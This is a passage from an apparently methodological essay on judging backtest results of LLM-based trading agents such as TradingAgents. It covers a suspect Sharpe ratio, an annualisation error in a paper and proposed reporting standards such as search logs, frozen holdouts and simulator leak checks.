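Luck in an unreported search isn't a convincing explanation for the Apple result either. The window had 61 trading days, so an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2. The best Sharpe ratio among 100 independent settings without skill would average about 5.1, and even the best among 10,000 would average only 7.8. The missing costs probably don't explain the result, because an agent that traded its whole portfolio's value every day would lose the 26.6% gain only if each trade cost about 0.39%, and trading shares as liquid as Apple's normally costs much less. A simulator error, a data leak or skill could produce such a ratio, but the paper doesn't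 give enough detail to tell them apart.

At least one set of figures is wrong or mislabeled. By the paper's own formula, a gain of 26.62% in a quarter of a year is an annual return of

$$1.2662^{4}-1\approx 157\%$$

but the paper gives 30.5%. Holding Apple has the same problem, with a three-month loss of 5.23% and an annual loss of 5.09%. A reader could notice this only because the paper gives the dates and the formula.

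The reproduction cited by Xu and colleagues tested TradingAgents on a portfolio of five stocks over a year, and costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. A drop of 0.21 would hardly matter to a ratio of 8.21. The gap between the published ratios and 0.43 is much larger, and costs don't explain it.

Over one year the standard error is about 1, so the reproduction can't show whether the agent has a little skill or none. But 0.43 is about five standard errors below the lowest published ratio, which is strong evidence that the original results don't carry over to a longer test. The reproduction covered a different period and calculated the ratio for a portfolio instead of single stocks, so it isn't a repeat of the same test. Xu and colleagues also note that the published figures aren't detailed enough to rebuild the ratio or account for all the costs.

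### What to add for a tuned agent

The six lines don't cover how the developer chose the stocks or whether the result held in several periods. Nguyen and Pham include both in their minimum standards. A report on an agent tuned on backtests needs three more items.

A full search record lets readers check the reported number of trials, which depends on what the developer chose to count. *Track or Follow?* (2026) describes a multi-agent trading system whose deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.41 when the calculation included all 73 trials registered in advance, but 0.66 when it included only the two headline candidates. Reporting only the second figure would have made the same returns look much better.

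Xu and colleagues say that a search log should include failed candidates, changes made after someone had seen the returns, and the decision to stop. The operator has to start the log before the first backtest, since nobody can reconstruct unrecorded experiments later. The operator should also publish the daily returns of every setting, because a reader can't calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of backtest overfitting from average scores. For 100 settings over one year, that is 25,200 numbers, which fit in a small file. With this file, a reader can remove near-duplicates, subtract market exposure and redo both calculations.

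The report should also give the dates on which the operator froze the agent and opened the holdout. It should state the rule for passing, the number of times the operator opened the holdout, and every result, including failures. Publishing a hash of the frozen files before the test lets others confirm that the agent didn't change. The hash doesn't stop an operator from freezing ten agents and mentioning only the one that passed, so operators should register every frozen agent in one public place.

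Finally, the operator should list the simulator checks and their results. "We checked for look-ahead" is too vague, because a check can miss leaks. Wang's replay check missed 12 of 48 planted leaks until the cutoffs fell on decision days. A useful list gives the number of leaks planted and caught, the oracle's Sharpe ratio, the average profit on random prices and the trading cost at which the agent breaks even. The operator should also list any skipped checks, because readers may otherwise assume that the simulator passed them.
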